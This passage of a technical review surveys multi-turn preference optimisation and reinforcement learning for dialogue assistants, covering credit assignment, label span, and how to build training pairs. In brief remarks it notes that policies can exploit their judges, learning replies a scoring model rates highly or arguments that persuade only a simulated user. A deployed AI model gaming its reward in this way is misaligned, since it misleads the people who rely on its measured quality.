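The reward can come from a learned judge, but often it comes from a direct check of the task. Training may then use no preference labels, although comparison within a group of conversations still determines which ones become more probable. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built eight environments with tasks such as planning a trip, persuading someone or guessing what a person is thinking of. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model played the user, while rules tracked progress and gave rewards. The assistant attempted each task eight times, with up to 16 turns per attempt.

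Qian and colleagues treated scoring a conversation and dividing the credit among its turns as separate problems. When all turns received equal credit, discounting later rewards so that early success counted for more raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.508 to 0.565. Two schemes that gave turns different credit scored lower, at 0.534 and 0.554. Training collapsed when each turn was credited with its own reward, because a clarifying question often earns nothing until a later turn succeeds. They conclude that simple rules for dividing credit can mislead, since important progress may come well before the reward.

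Their best model had a higher average than GPT-4o (0.445) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.470). Most of this lead came from environments used in training. In the three environments they kept for testing, the model scored far below GPT-4o on the guessing game (0.56 against 0.85), slightly below it on finding out users' intentions, and about the same on answering questions with a search tool.

Later work keeps the basic design. *MIMESIS* (2026) follows the UserRL version of GRPO. It uses a trained simulator that stays frozen while the assistant learns, and its loss covers only the assistant's tokens. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) uses 32 GPUs and samples 32 conversations of up to seven exchanges for each prompt, which is up to 448 messages. Even eight ten-turn conversations take 152 messages, compared with 29 for a REFUEL pair.

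### Dividing the credit among turns

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) points out that GRPO doesn't solve the credit assignment problem, because all the turns in a conversation share one advantage. When every conversation in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from them. The paper's method keeps the final reward and adds credit based on how the user reacts to each turn.

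*MICA* (2026), which concerns emotional-support dialogue, combines each turn's immediate reward with the rewards that follow it. The paper explains that the alternatives are difficult because branching at every turn soon requires too many conversations, and a critic's errors can accumulate over a long conversation.

If a judge supplies a reward r_h for every turn, *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) averages the rewards within each conversation and computes the mean and standard deviation of those averages across the group. It then subtracts this mean from each r_h and divides by the standard deviation to get the turn's advantage. The turn advantages in a conversation therefore average to its ordinary GRPO advantage. The method trains user simulators, but the same calculation would work for assistants. *From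 Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes other approaches, including SWEET-RL, whose critic has access to information that the policy lacks.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, derive turn rewards from the final outcome alone. Their method, ITPO, trains a second language model, π_J, as a judge. It starts as a copy of the policy, and its log-ratios serve as rewards:

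u_h = β · log [ π_J(y_h | s_h) / π_ref(y_h | s_h) ]

Each round has four steps:

1. The policy holds a group of conversations with a simulator, and each receives an outcome R between 0 and 1.
2. Training adjusts the judge so that σ(Σ u_h) predicts R.
3. The software calculates u_h for every turn and, in the normalised version, uses these values to divide R among the turns.
4. The policy updates on advantages that compare each turn's reward with rewards for the same turn number in the other conversations.

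Step 2 uses the same sum of log-ratios as whole-conversation DPO, but computes it with a separate judge and fits it to an outcome rather than a comparison. The idea that the log-ratios can recover each turn's contribution also comes from the theory behind DPO. Wang and colleagues sum over whole turns because rewards for individual tokens fluctuated during training. In one tutoring conversation, the judge consistently ranked the first turn highest after 20 updates, while the token rewards kept fluctuating.

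The judge's sums rose with the outcomes, but the scale of the relationship drifted. The normalised version, Norm-ITPO, corrects for this by giving each turn a share of R:

reward_h = R · exp(u_h / κ) / Σ_i exp(u_i / κ)

A small κ gives nearly all of R to the highest-scoring turn, and a large κ divides R almost equally. With κ = 0.5, R = 0.9 and turn scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the rewards are 0.50, 0.22 and 0.18. The shares are always positive, so a bad turn in a successful conversation still receives some reward. When a conversation fails completely, R is 0 and every turn receives 0, so the method cannot identify the turn that caused the failure.

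Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model simulating the user. All the measures below run from 0 to 100.

| Training | Maths tutoring, accuracy | Document writing, overlap with target text | Medical advice, diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| GRPO, outcome only | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| GRPO, credit divided by a prompted judge | 30.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 |
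| GRPO, implicit token rewards | 30.2 | 39.5 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, ITPO | 26.4 | 44.6 | 67.6 |
| GRPO, Norm-ITPO | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |
| Critic, outcome only | 26.8 | 40.6 | 58.4 |
| Critic, Norm-ITPO | 27.2 | 45.2 | 62.4 |

Norm-ITPO beats outcome-only training on all three tasks, with or without a critic. Its lead over a prompted judge is small in tutoring and writing, and in tutoring, plain ITPO does no better than outcome-only training. Using a critic improves results in writing but makes them clearly worse in medical advice.

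To check whether the turn rewards made sense, three experts picked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. Norm-ITPO matched 48 of their 64 choices and ITPO 47, while random choice would match 16. Gemini 3 Pro matched 58. The prompted judge in the table was a much smaller model, so the experiment does not show that implicit rewards are better than a strong judge's verdicts. Implicit rewards do avoid the need to prompt a strong judge about every conversation, which would slow training considerably.

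### Exploration and exploitable judges

Online reinforcement learning lets the policy train on histories it produces itself and learn approaches absent from the original pairs. However, it can only reinforce what the policy already does sometimes, so Qian and colleagues still needed good demonstrations for useful exploration. They first fine-tuned their models on conversations generated by GPT-4o, and models that skipped this step stopped improving early, at lower scores.

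The case for general preferences is weaker than the theory suggests. Lang and colleagues found that MTPO beat multi-turn RLHF even in a car-selling task where a Bradley-Terry model had produced the labels. The preferences in that task had no cycles, so the ability to represent cycles cannot fully explain MTPO's advantage. They suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model.

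More effective optimisation can also make a flawed judge more harmful. When Lang and colleagues trained on judgements of single turns, the equilibrium-seeking method generally did worse than ordinary RLHF. They suspect that it came closer to the equilibrium of an inaccurate preference model, while RLHF stayed nearer to the reference policy. Qian and colleagues dropped the penalty for moving away from the reference policy to encourage exploration. Dropping it is safer when a rule can check success, such as whether the assistant booked the right flight, than when success means changing a simulated user's mind, because an argument that persuades a language model may not persuade a person.

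Wang and colleagues retrain the judge in every round, which keeps its training data up to date with the policy's current conversations. But their judge learns from outcomes that software can score automatically. If only people can tell whether a conversation went well, retraining the judge requires new human labels, so learning a judge saves less labelling.

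## Should a preference label cover a turn, a segment or a whole conversation?

The span of a preference label can mean how much of the conversation the judge sees or how many replies the training loss covers, and the two can differ. Zhang and colleagues ranked clarifying questions after simulated users had responded to them, but the loss covered only the questions. Most experiments on span change both at once, and often the training data too, which helps to explain why their results conflict.

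### Teaching a simulated student

Lang and colleagues built an environment called Education Dialogue, in which a teacher explains a topic such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution to a student. The student prefers a certain way of learning, such as hands-on activities, and may become anxious, rude or disengaged if the teacher uses another. The teacher does not know this preference at the start. Lang and colleagues used example conversations written by Google's Gemini Ultra to fine-tune two small T5 language models, one to play the teacher and one to play the student. Gemini Ultra then compared pairs of conversations between these models. Its instructions defined good teaching, apart from whether the student understood the topic, as clear, enthusiastic and open to questions.

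For the turn-level baselines, the teacher model wrote two replies at each turn, and Gemini labelled them in one of two ways:

- Predicted effect: Gemini read the conversation so far and judged which reply would lead to a better interaction.
- Simulated continuation: the conversation continued to its end from each reply, and Gemini compared the two results.

Lang and colleagues trained policies on both kinds of label, using ordinary RLHF and Nash-MD, the single-turn method that MTPO-τ extends. The conversation-level methods learned from comparisons of complete conversations. A prompted Flan-T5 model, whose judgements correlated with Gemini's, judged the results on 1,600 conversations for each pair of methods, with three training seeds per method. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each conversation-level method won.

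| Opponent | Conversation-level RLHF | MTPO | MTPO-τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 78.8 | 90.9 | 90.7 |
| Turn-level RLHF, predicted effect | 60.1 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Turn-level RLHF, simulated continuation | 59.2 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Turn-level Nash-MD, predicted effect | 67.2 | 71.9 | 75.8 |
| Turn-level Nash-MD, simulated continuation | 55.0 | 70.2 | 73.0 |
| Conversation-level RLHF | – | 56.7 | 58.8 |
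| MTPO | 43.3 | – | 56.1 |

Every conversation-level method beat every turn-level one. The fairest tests compare methods that use the same type of algorithm. Conversation-level RLHF won about 60% of its comparisons with turn-level RLHF, but the standard deviation across seeds was 5 to 6 points, so the size of this lead is uncertain. MTPO-τ won 73 to 76% of its comparisons with Nash-MD, its turn-level counterpart, with standard deviations below 3 points.

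The win rates do not form a simple ranking, however. Against the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, turn-level RLHF with predicted effects won 83.6% of comparisons and conversation-level RLHF won 78.8%. Yet conversation-level RLHF won 60% of direct comparisons between the two, rather than the 42% expected if all the policies lay on one Bradley-Terry scale.

Letting the judge see the rest of the conversation made little difference on its own. Policies trained on simulated continuations won 48.5% of comparisons against those trained on predicted effects when both used RLHF, and 49% when both used Nash-MD. Lang and colleagues suggest that labels from simulated continuations become outdated as the policy changes. They also point out that comparing two replies to the same history does not show whether a different history would have been better. The instructions may also have made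 prediction easy, because a judge can recognise enthusiasm or an invitation to ask questions in a single reply.

Baruch and colleagues did find a benefit from look-ahead. Counselling models trained with a look-ahead of five messages scored higher than models trained without one on session satisfaction and the working alliance between counsellor and patient. The look-ahead changes what the judge is shown, but the loss covers one reply with or without it. Unlike the turn-level baselines in Education Dialogue, their method produces new labels after each policy update, which may help. But the evaluation measured the same qualities as the training labels, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce replies that the scoring model rates highly.

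Gemini Ultra also judged four of the teaching policies itself, on 1,000 conversations per pairing. Turn-level RLHF here means the version with predicted effects.

| Comparison | Win rate, 770 million parameters | Win rate, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-level RLHF over fine-tuning only | 79.4% | 70.5% |
| Conversation-level RLHF over fine-tuning only | 83.6% | 89.9% |
| MTPO-τ over fine-tuning only | 91.4% | 95.9% |
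| Conversation-level RLHF over turn-level RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO-τ over turn-level RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO-τ over conversation-level RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The advantage of conversation-level feedback was much larger for the 3-billion-parameter model. The 95.1% for MTPO-τ overstates the effect of span, because MTPO-τ also uses a different algorithm from turn-level RLHF. The 82.0% for conversation-level RLHF is a better measure. The 95.1% may also be a misprint. Lang and colleagues give 0.951 for MTPO-τ against turn-level RLHF and 0.069 for the reverse, which add up to 1.02, while every other pair in the table adds up to 1. Correcting it to 93.1% would not change the conclusion.

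The second environment, Car Dealer, has no turn-level baseline, so its results compare kinds of feedback, not how much of the conversation a label covers. A policy trained directly on sale prices reached an average price of 58.4, and MTPO reached 57.1 using preferences derived from those prices. When MTPO and RLHF each had to learn a judge from a fixed set of preferences, MTPO reached 58.6 and RLHF 53.2. The 95% confidence intervals were at most ±0.3.

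Lang and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, with small models and prompted environments. Gemini supplied all the preferences in Education Dialogue, and they say the aim there is to match its preferences rather than a human rater's. The results therefore show that conversation-level training matches Gemini's preferences better, but they don't show that students would learn more.

### One reply, a segment or everything

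*SDPO* compares variants of DPO that apply the preference label to different spans of a conversation. All the methods started from the same fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The test used 90 SOTOPIA scenarios with five pairs of characters each, and the agent talked to a copy of itself, to GPT-4o and to GPT-4o-mini. The last column averages the goal and relationship scores over all three partners.

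| Training | What the loss covers | Goal, with itself | Goal, with GPT-4o | Goal, with GPT-4o-mini | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | – | 7.81 | 7.53 | 7.18 | 5.16 |
| Turn-level DPO | One reply | 7.95 | 7.80 | 7.32 | 5.34 |
| ETO | Whole conversation | 8.29 | 8.02 | 7.38 | 5.45 |
| DMPO | Whole conversation, weighted | 8.28 | 8.00 | 7.41 | 5.43 |
| SDPO | Segment | 8.56 | 8.13 | 7.53 | 5.63 |

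Further fine-tuning on SDPO's chosen conversations reached only 5.17, so most of SDPO's gain depends on the contrast with the rejected ones.

These results come from a single test run, which the developers justify by saying that scores remained stable. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) gives 95% intervals of about 0.4 points either side for average goal scores over 450 SOTOPIA tasks, while SDPO's lead over ETO is 0.27 points in self-chat and 0.11 with GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because that study tested models with much lower scores, and because comparing two agents on the same tasks can reduce the uncertainty. SDPO also came first on all six measures, and again on all four measures in a repeat with a Mistral model, which makes a chance result less likely. However, each method produced only one trained model per experiment.

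ETO and DMPO also used different training data. They kept the rejected conversations from SDPO's 1,019 pairs but matched them with new chosen conversations sampled from the start. Their lower scores could therefore reflect the longer span, the lack of a shared history or the different chosen conversations.

Turn-level DPO used the first differing reply in each SDPO pair, which makes for a closer comparison. But the chosen side had won because of everything that followed the branch point. If the agent's second reply after that point rescued the negotiation, turn-level DPO rewarded the first reply and never trained on the second. It may have scored low because one reply is too short a span for a label based on a whole conversation, rather than because turn-level labels are bad in general.

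*DynSess* (2026) also trains on segments, for agents that play fictional characters. The paper argues that comparing single replies misses behaviour over longer stretches, and its loss compares two segments that follow the same history and have the same number of turns.

### What segment length reveals about the theory

The SDPO experiments also varied the segment length but used the same pairs of conversations. A length of 3 below probably means two replies by the agent. Each cell gives the goal score followed by the relationship score.

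| Rejected length | Chosen length | With itself | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 / 3.28 | 7.80 / 2.97 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 / 3.64 | 8.10 / 3.13 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 / 3.60 | 8.09 / 3.11 |
| Selected by GPT-4o | Same as rejected | 8.56 / 3.69 | 8.13 / 3.16 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 / 3.08 | 7.68 / 2.81 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 / 3.16 | 7.91 / 2.92 |
| 3 | 1 | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | Collapsed | Collapsed |
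| Everything after the faulty turn | Everything after the faulty turn | 8.19 / 3.34 | 7.97 / 3.01 |

Extending the segment from 1 to 3 brought most of the gain, and extending it to 5 added nothing. Letting GPT-4o choose the length raised the self-chat goal score from 8.40 to 8.56, even though it usually chose 3. The other lengths it chose may have been unusually helpful, but a gap of this size could also be ordinary variation between training runs.

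ETO, which trains on separately sampled conversations, scored 8.29 in conversation with itself and 8.02 with GPT-4o. Training on everything after the faulty turn did slightly worse, so a shared history brought no visible benefit on its own. SDPO's advantage seems to come mainly from leaving out the end of the conversation.

*SDPO* cites its poor results with unequal lengths as support for its theory, in which a term containing the partition function cancels only when the lengths match. But that term would be the same size whichever side was longer, and training collapsed only when the rejected side was longer. A simpler explanation is the shortcut already described, where the model makes all its replies less probable. Suppose the rejected segment has two replies, the chosen one has one, and β is 0.1. Lowering all three log-ratios by 50 raises the margin by 0.1 × (100 − 50) = 5, which is enough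 to make the loss almost zero even though the model has learned nothing about which reply was better.

A longer chosen side allows the opposite shortcut, which caused no collapse but can still interfere with learning from the comparison. Adding one more chosen reply to the single-reply pairs lowered the self-chat goal score from 7.95 to 7.77, slightly below the score before preference training.

In the main results, comparing DMPO with ETO tests the theory more directly, because both used the same pairs and DMPO's length normalisation removes the partition function that supposedly harms ETO. DMPO averaged 5.43 and ETO 5.45. In the repeat with Mistral, DMPO was ahead by about 0.02 on average. DMPO also gives later turns less weight, which could have offset a benefit from the normalisation, but these scores give no evidence that the partition function matters much in practice.

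The ablation does not prove the rival account of Xiong and colleagues either. Their derivation supports the plain sum for complete conversations of unequal length when the partner's responses are deterministic, whereas the ablation cuts every rejected segment to one fixed length and every chosen segment to another. A better test would make the chosen side longer in half the pairs and the rejected side longer in the other half. The shortcut would then stop working, while the disputed term would remain in every pair.

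### Separate labels for the replies after a mistake

A loss can cover several replies that are labelled separately. *From Utterance to Vividity* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces adaptive local preference optimisation (ALPO) for translating film and television subtitles. The model samples 15 translations of each line, and another model scores them. One of the three best is then added to the context for the next line. Each line has its own preference pair, and the loss ignores lines whose candidates are too similar.

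The difference from SDPO lies in where the addition happens. For two replies with margins m_1 and m_2 between the chosen and rejected versions, and with weights w_1 and w_2, the losses are

L_SDPO = −log σ( m_1 + m_2 )

L_ALPO = −w_1 · log σ( m_1 ) − w_2 · log σ( m_2 )

Suppose the margins are 2 and −1, so the policy ranks the first pair correctly and the second wrongly. SDPO adds the margins to get 1 and gives both replies the same update weight, 0.27. ALPO can weight the pairs differently only because it has a separate judgement for each reply. With w_1 and w_2 both set to 0.5, it gives the first pair a weight of 0.06 and the second 0.37, so training concentrates on the pair the policy still gets wrong.

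Cui and colleagues also tried ALPO on SOTOPIA, sampling single replies turn by turn from the faulty turn onwards. In self-chat, ALPO scored 8.41 for goals and 3.56 for relationships, compared with 8.56 and 3.69 for SDPO. With GPT-4o as the partner, ALPO scored 8.21 and 3.19, compared with 8.13 and 3.16 for SDPO. Both methods scored well above DPO trained on the first differing reply. Separate labels worked about as well as a joint one, as long as training continued past that first reply. Cui and colleagues copied the SDPO scores from the original paper rather than rerunning SDPO, so differences this small don't establish which method is better.

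### Turn pairs against dialogue pairs in games

Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025), in *PLAYPEN*, trained models on conversational games in which a program can check the rules and the result. In Taboo, for example, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the other guesses it. Horst and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama models on successful games by many different models, then applied DPO in one of two forms:

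- Whole-dialogue DPO paired a successful game with a failed or aborted one that had the same starting position. This gave 10,123 pairs.
- Turn-level DPO took a turn from a successful game and paired it with a different reply to the same history. This gave about 86,000 pairs according to the text of the paper, or 87,626 according to its table.

Each score below is the percentage of games that a model played by the rules, multiplied by the average quality of its play in those games. Training used seven games (six for DPO), and the remaining games tested performance on unfamiliar ones. The table also includes GRPO, which Horst and colleagues ran only on the smaller model.

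| Training | 8B, trained games | 8B, unseen games | 70B, trained games | 70B, unseen games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 47.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.1 | 22.5 | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then whole-dialogue DPO | 32.3 | 19.5 | 36.9 | 45.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then turn-level DPO | 33.3 | 21.0 | 38.7 | 50.7 |
| GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 | – | – |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 24.3 | 31.8 | – | – |

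Turn-level DPO beat whole-dialogue DPO in all four comparisons, by 5 points for the larger model on unseen games and by 1 to 2 points in the other three. Neither method improved on the fine-tuned model it started from. Horst and colleagues suspect that the cause is likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes even the chosen outputs less probable.

On the trained games, the overall scores obscure a trade-off between following the rules and playing well. The larger model followed the rules to the end in 68% of games after turn-level DPO but only 52% after whole-dialogue DPO. The games it completed were of higher quality after whole-dialogue DPO, scoring 70 compared with 57. The smaller model showed the same pattern. The extra rule violations might arise because whole-dialogue DPO trains the model against every move in a failed game, including the many in the correct format. The quality scores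 may overstate the advantage of whole-dialogue DPO if the games its model failed to complete were the harder ones.

This comparison cannot isolate the effect of span. Turn-level DPO had more than eight times as many pairs as whole-dialogue DPO, although each whole-dialogue pair trains the model on several replies. The mix of games also differed. Taboo made up 46% of the whole-dialogue pairs but 23% of the turn-level pairs, while the standard version of Wordle, a word-guessing game, made up 3% of the whole-dialogue pairs and 16% of the turn-level pairs.

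Turn labels can also be wrong, because Horst and colleagues assume that every turn in a successful game was good. In their example of Taboo, the word is "ugly", and the first clue leads the partner to guess "eyesore" before the second produces the right answer. Since the players won, turn-level DPO would treat the misleading first clue as a chosen reply. Turn-level DPO still did better than whole-dialogue DPO.

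GRPO also gives each game a single score, yet it was the only method that improved the smaller model on unseen games. Whole-conversation feedback therefore does not have to harm generalisation, which also depends on how training uses that feedback.

### Choosing a span

DPO on whole conversations beat DPO on single replies in SOTOPIA but lost to it in the games. This may be because single-reply DPO trained on only one reply per conversation in SOTOPIA, whereas in the games it could draw pairs from every turn of a successful dialogue. ALPO fits this explanation, since it also compares single replies but at several turns.

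For DPO on a fixed set of branched conversations, the best-supported choice is to label a segment of about two replies, starting at a mistake. SDPO's segment-length experiment is the only one covered here that varies the labelled span while keeping the conversations the same. Labelling such segments requires a judge that can locate the mistake and a simulator that can resume the conversation from there. If a judge can assess individual replies reliably, separate labels for each turn seem to work about as well and avoid the choice of segment length.

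Whole-conversation labels make more sense when success is clear only at the end and nobody can say which turn was responsible. Their best results come from reinforcement learning, where the policy can try many conversations and a critic or a group average helps separate good choices from lucky ones. The Education Dialogue results support this use, although the turn-level baselines there learned from comparisons that differed in more than length.

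The best choice may be different when people supply the labels, because longer spans take more time to read. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes collecting pairwise preferences over long conversations as often impractical. Models and programs did the labelling in all of these experiments, so the results don't account for human reading time. A rater could compare several pairs of single replies in the time it takes to compare two ten-turn conversations, and none of these studies tested which would train the better assistant.

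## Turning ranked conversations into training pairs

Developers usually sample several outputs from each prompt, but the DPO loss accepts only two at a time, so they need rules for scoring the outputs and choosing which to pair. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recipe, used for a family of Japanese models. For each prompt, the model generated four replies at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature sets how random the sampling is). Another model, gpt-oss-120b, scored their helpfulness from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring reply became the chosen reply and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected reply. The developers kept a pair only if the best score was above 6, the gap was at least 2, and neither reply was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. When several replies tied for the lowest score, the developers used up to two of them as rejected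 replies.

### Six conversations about Lisbon

The same rules work for whole conversations. Suppose the policy talks six times to a simulated user who wants to visit Lisbon, with these invented results:

| Conversation | What the assistant does | Score | Assistant's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Asks for the dates, books correctly and explains the fare | 9 | 600 |
| B | Asks for the dates and books correctly | 8 | 420 |
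| C | Asks for the dates twice and books correctly | 8 | 500 |
| D | Guesses the dates, then corrects the booking | 6 | 440 |
| E | Guesses the dates and leaves the booking wrong | 3 | 500 |
| F | Ends without a booking | 3 | 300 |

The number of pairs depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Resulting pairs (chosen > rejected) |
|---|---|
| Best against worst, breaking ties at random | 1: A > E or A > F |
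| Best against up to two tied for worst | 2: A > E, A > F |
| The same, with a length ratio of at most 1.5 | 1: A > E |
| Every pair with different scores | 13: A > B, C, D, E, F; B > D, E, F; C > D, E, F; D > E, F |
| Every pair with a gap of at least 2 | 11: the same without A > B and A > C |
| The same, with a length ratio of at most 1.5 | 9: also without A > F and C > F |
| Each against an expert's conversation that scores 9, dropping ties, as in ETO | 5: expert > B, C, D, E, F |
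| Scores below 7 rejected, with new continuations as the chosen side, as in *SDPO* | Up to 3, with D, E and F rejected |

Pairing only the best conversation with the worst leaves out four of the six. Using every pair includes them, but some conversations are then preferred in one pair and rejected in another. At the start of training all pairs have equal weight, so the net push on a conversation is proportional to its wins minus its losses. With all 13 pairs, that is +5 for A, +2 for B and C, −1 for D, and −4 for E and F. A single misjudgment can also affect several pairs. If the judge overrated A, five of the 13 labels may be wrong.

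Ties are common, so there needs to be a rule for handling them. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared the final answers of two policies and called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. Forcing a choice between such answers would produce nearly random labels. *RaTA-Tool* (2026), which trains a model to select software tools, discards any request whose candidates all rank equally.

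### How large should the gap be?

Requiring a minimum score gap between the two conversations in a pair makes it less likely that scoring errors put them in the wrong order. Suppose half of the variance in the scores reflects real differences in quality and the other half is error, with both normally distributed. Two conversations whose scores differ by half a standard deviation are then in the right order 64% of the time. This rises to 76% with a gap of one standard deviation and 92% with a gap of two.

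However, the effect of a fixed cutoff depends on how lenient the judge is. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), three judges ranked models almost identically, but one was 3 to 4 percentage points more lenient, and their scores for a single model differed by as much as 8.7 points. Changing the judge may therefore change which conversations score above a cutoff of 6, even if their order stays the same.

Filtering can also change the mix of tasks. For the smaller LLM-jp-4 model, one set of mathematics problems supplied 5,000 pairs at each of the two lower reasoning settings but only 874 at the highest. Perhaps the four answers more often received similar scores when the model reasoned for longer.

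Researchers disagree about whether training itself benefits from making the gap in quality as wide as possible or from keeping it small (*Differential Information Distribution*, 2025). Xiao, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), using single replies from four Llama and Mistral models and up to 200 samples per prompt. When they paired the best reply with the worst, drawing more samples did not steadily improve the trained model and often made it worse.

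Xiao and colleagues then picked seven points in each prompt's distribution of scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. Training on each of the 21 possible pairings showed that the rejected reply should come from two standard deviations below the mean, not from the very bottom. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, pairing this reply with one from two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best reply with the worst. Pairs with small gaps in score did much worse. Pairing replies from one and two standard deviations above the mean gave a win rate of 34.6%. Pairing best with worst produced the lowest training loss, which they take as a possible sign of overfitting.

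Their practical recipe takes the best of all the samples as chosen and the worst of five random samples as rejected. They say the worst of five approximates a sample two standard deviations below the mean, but in a normal distribution it averages only 1.2 below, while the worst of 200 averages 2.7 below. When choosing the rejected sample, avoiding the most extreme failures may therefore matter more than matching an exact distance from the mean.

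In the Lisbon example, two standard deviations below the mean is a score of 1.3, which is lower than the score of any of the six conversations, so the rule would still select E or F. The problem with pairing the best with the worst appears only with far more samples than most developers can practically generate for conversations. A ten-turn conversation takes 19 generated messages, so six conversations take 114 and 200 would take 3,800.

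### Failures worth learning from

Shi and colleagues found a similar effect when they tested DMPO on the agent tasks from the ETO experiments. The chosen side was always an expert's demonstration. The rejected side was an attempt by the fine-tuned model, which often repeated actions or produced meaningless words. They used these faulty attempts in the noisy setting and only the remaining attempts in the clean setting. The scores below are average rewards from 0 to 1 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The plain sum in the clean setting is ETO.

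| Training | Shopping | Science, familiar tasks | Science, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| Plain sum, noisy | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.576 |
| DMPO, noisy | 0.666 | 0.619 | 0.584 |
| Plain sum, clean | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO, clean | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |

Filtering raised DMPO's score by 5.2% on shopping and by an average of 11.3% on the two science tests, at least doubling the gain over supervised fine-tuning in every column. It also made more difference than replacing the plain sum with DMPO. However, ETO explores the tasks repeatedly, so filtering may not explain all of ETO's improvement. A coherent attempt that buys the wrong product teaches a model more about shopping than gibberish does, because it shows a mistake the model might really make.

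The best discount factor, γ, also depended on the noise. On the shopping tasks, small values worked best in the noisy setting and larger ones in the clean setting. Small values concentrate training on the opening turns, which helps when the later turns are meaningless but discards useful information when they contain real mistakes.

To study length, Shi and colleagues divided the noisy science attempts into three groups by maximum length, with the same number of pairs in each. As the rejected attempts got longer, scores after training with the plain sum dropped quickly, while DMPO's held steady. Shi and colleagues credit this to DMPO's length normalisation, but giving less weight to later turns could have the same effect. Across two base models and three kinds of task, DMPO beat the plain sum in eight of ten noisy comparisons and lost the other two, both on familiar household tasks.

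### When better conversations train a worse model

Another question is whether the chosen responses should come from a stronger model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a clear quality gap between chosen and rejected responses is not enough. If the pairs contain no high-quality responses, the loss does not directly make such responses more probable.

*SDPO* describes an experiment in which higher quality did not help. The developers had GPT-4-turbo replace their agent when generating the chosen continuations, with a copy of the agent as its partner in both cases. GPT-4-turbo's continuations scored higher on both goals and relationships. Yet the agent trained on them did worse than the one trained on its own continuations:

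| Source of the chosen side | Goal / relationship, with itself | Goal / relationship, with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.81 / 3.05 | 7.53 / 2.78 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 8.11 / 3.35 | 7.90 / 3.01 |
| The agent itself | 8.42 / 3.56 | 7.96 / 3.09 |

In self-chat, GPT-4-turbo's continuations produced about half the gain in the goal score. With GPT-4o as the partner, the difference was only 0.06, which could easily be due to chance in a single test run.

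The developers observed during training that the agent gave GPT-4-turbo's segments a much lower probability than the rejected ones, and they suggest that this unusually large difference explains the poor result. Earlier fine-tuning on GPT-4-turbo's conversations had evidently not removed the difference. A low starting probability alone does not change the DPO margin, since every log-ratio starts at zero. But when different models write the two sides, the agent can widen the margin by learning to recognise GPT-4-turbo's wording instead of its negotiating strategy.

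*SDPO* found the same pattern. For the same number of samples, conversations generated from the start scored higher than continuations from the faulty turn, but the methods that trained on the higher-scoring conversations did worse. The choice of partner also mattered. Training only on pairs from conversations with GPT-4o gave a self-chat goal score of 8.09, and combining them with the self-chat pairs gave 8.56. The combined set was also larger, so the variety of partners may not explain the whole gain.

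### Pairs built without a judge's score

If the right course of action is known in advance, developers can construct both sides directly. Jung and colleagues describe a tool-using assistant as moving through five states:

1. The conversation has just begun.
2. The assistant knows which tool to use but lacks some details.
3. It has all the details.
4. It has called the tool and is waiting for the result.
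5. The result has arrived.

When a user leaves out the travel dates, the preferred conversation follows the path 1→2→3→4→5. The rejected conversation skips state 2 (1→3→4→5), so the assistant invents the dates. When the user has given every detail, the labels switch and the shorter path is preferred. When the assistant declines an impossible request, it stays in state 1.

Jung and colleagues started from an existing collection of tool-use dialogues. They had a GPT-4 model remove details from the requests and write the clarifying questions and answers, and they made some requests impossible by deleting the necessary tool from the list. This produced 16,794 pairs without human labels. About half were easy, with at most one clarifying question, and the rest were hard, with several missing details or no suitable tool.

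Training on either the easy or the hard pairs raised the score for asking about missing details from 0.639 to 0.778. The full set reached 0.917 in the main experiment, but the paper's table on difficulty also lists 0.778 for the full set, even though the text describes an improvement. The easy pairs contained no impossible requests, yet training on them also improved the assistant's ability to decline such requests. However, another 8-billion-parameter model's score for declining fell from 0.913 to 0.826 after training on the full set. Only 1,129 of the pairs taught the assistant to decline directly. Designed pairs avoid scoring errors but cover only the mistakes their designers thought of.

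Bai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Be Sure*, replace the judge's opinion with a measure of uncertainty. Their assistant recommends films. At a given point in the conversation, they ask it five times for a list of five films and calculate the entropy of the results:

H = −Σ_r p(r) · log₂ p(r)

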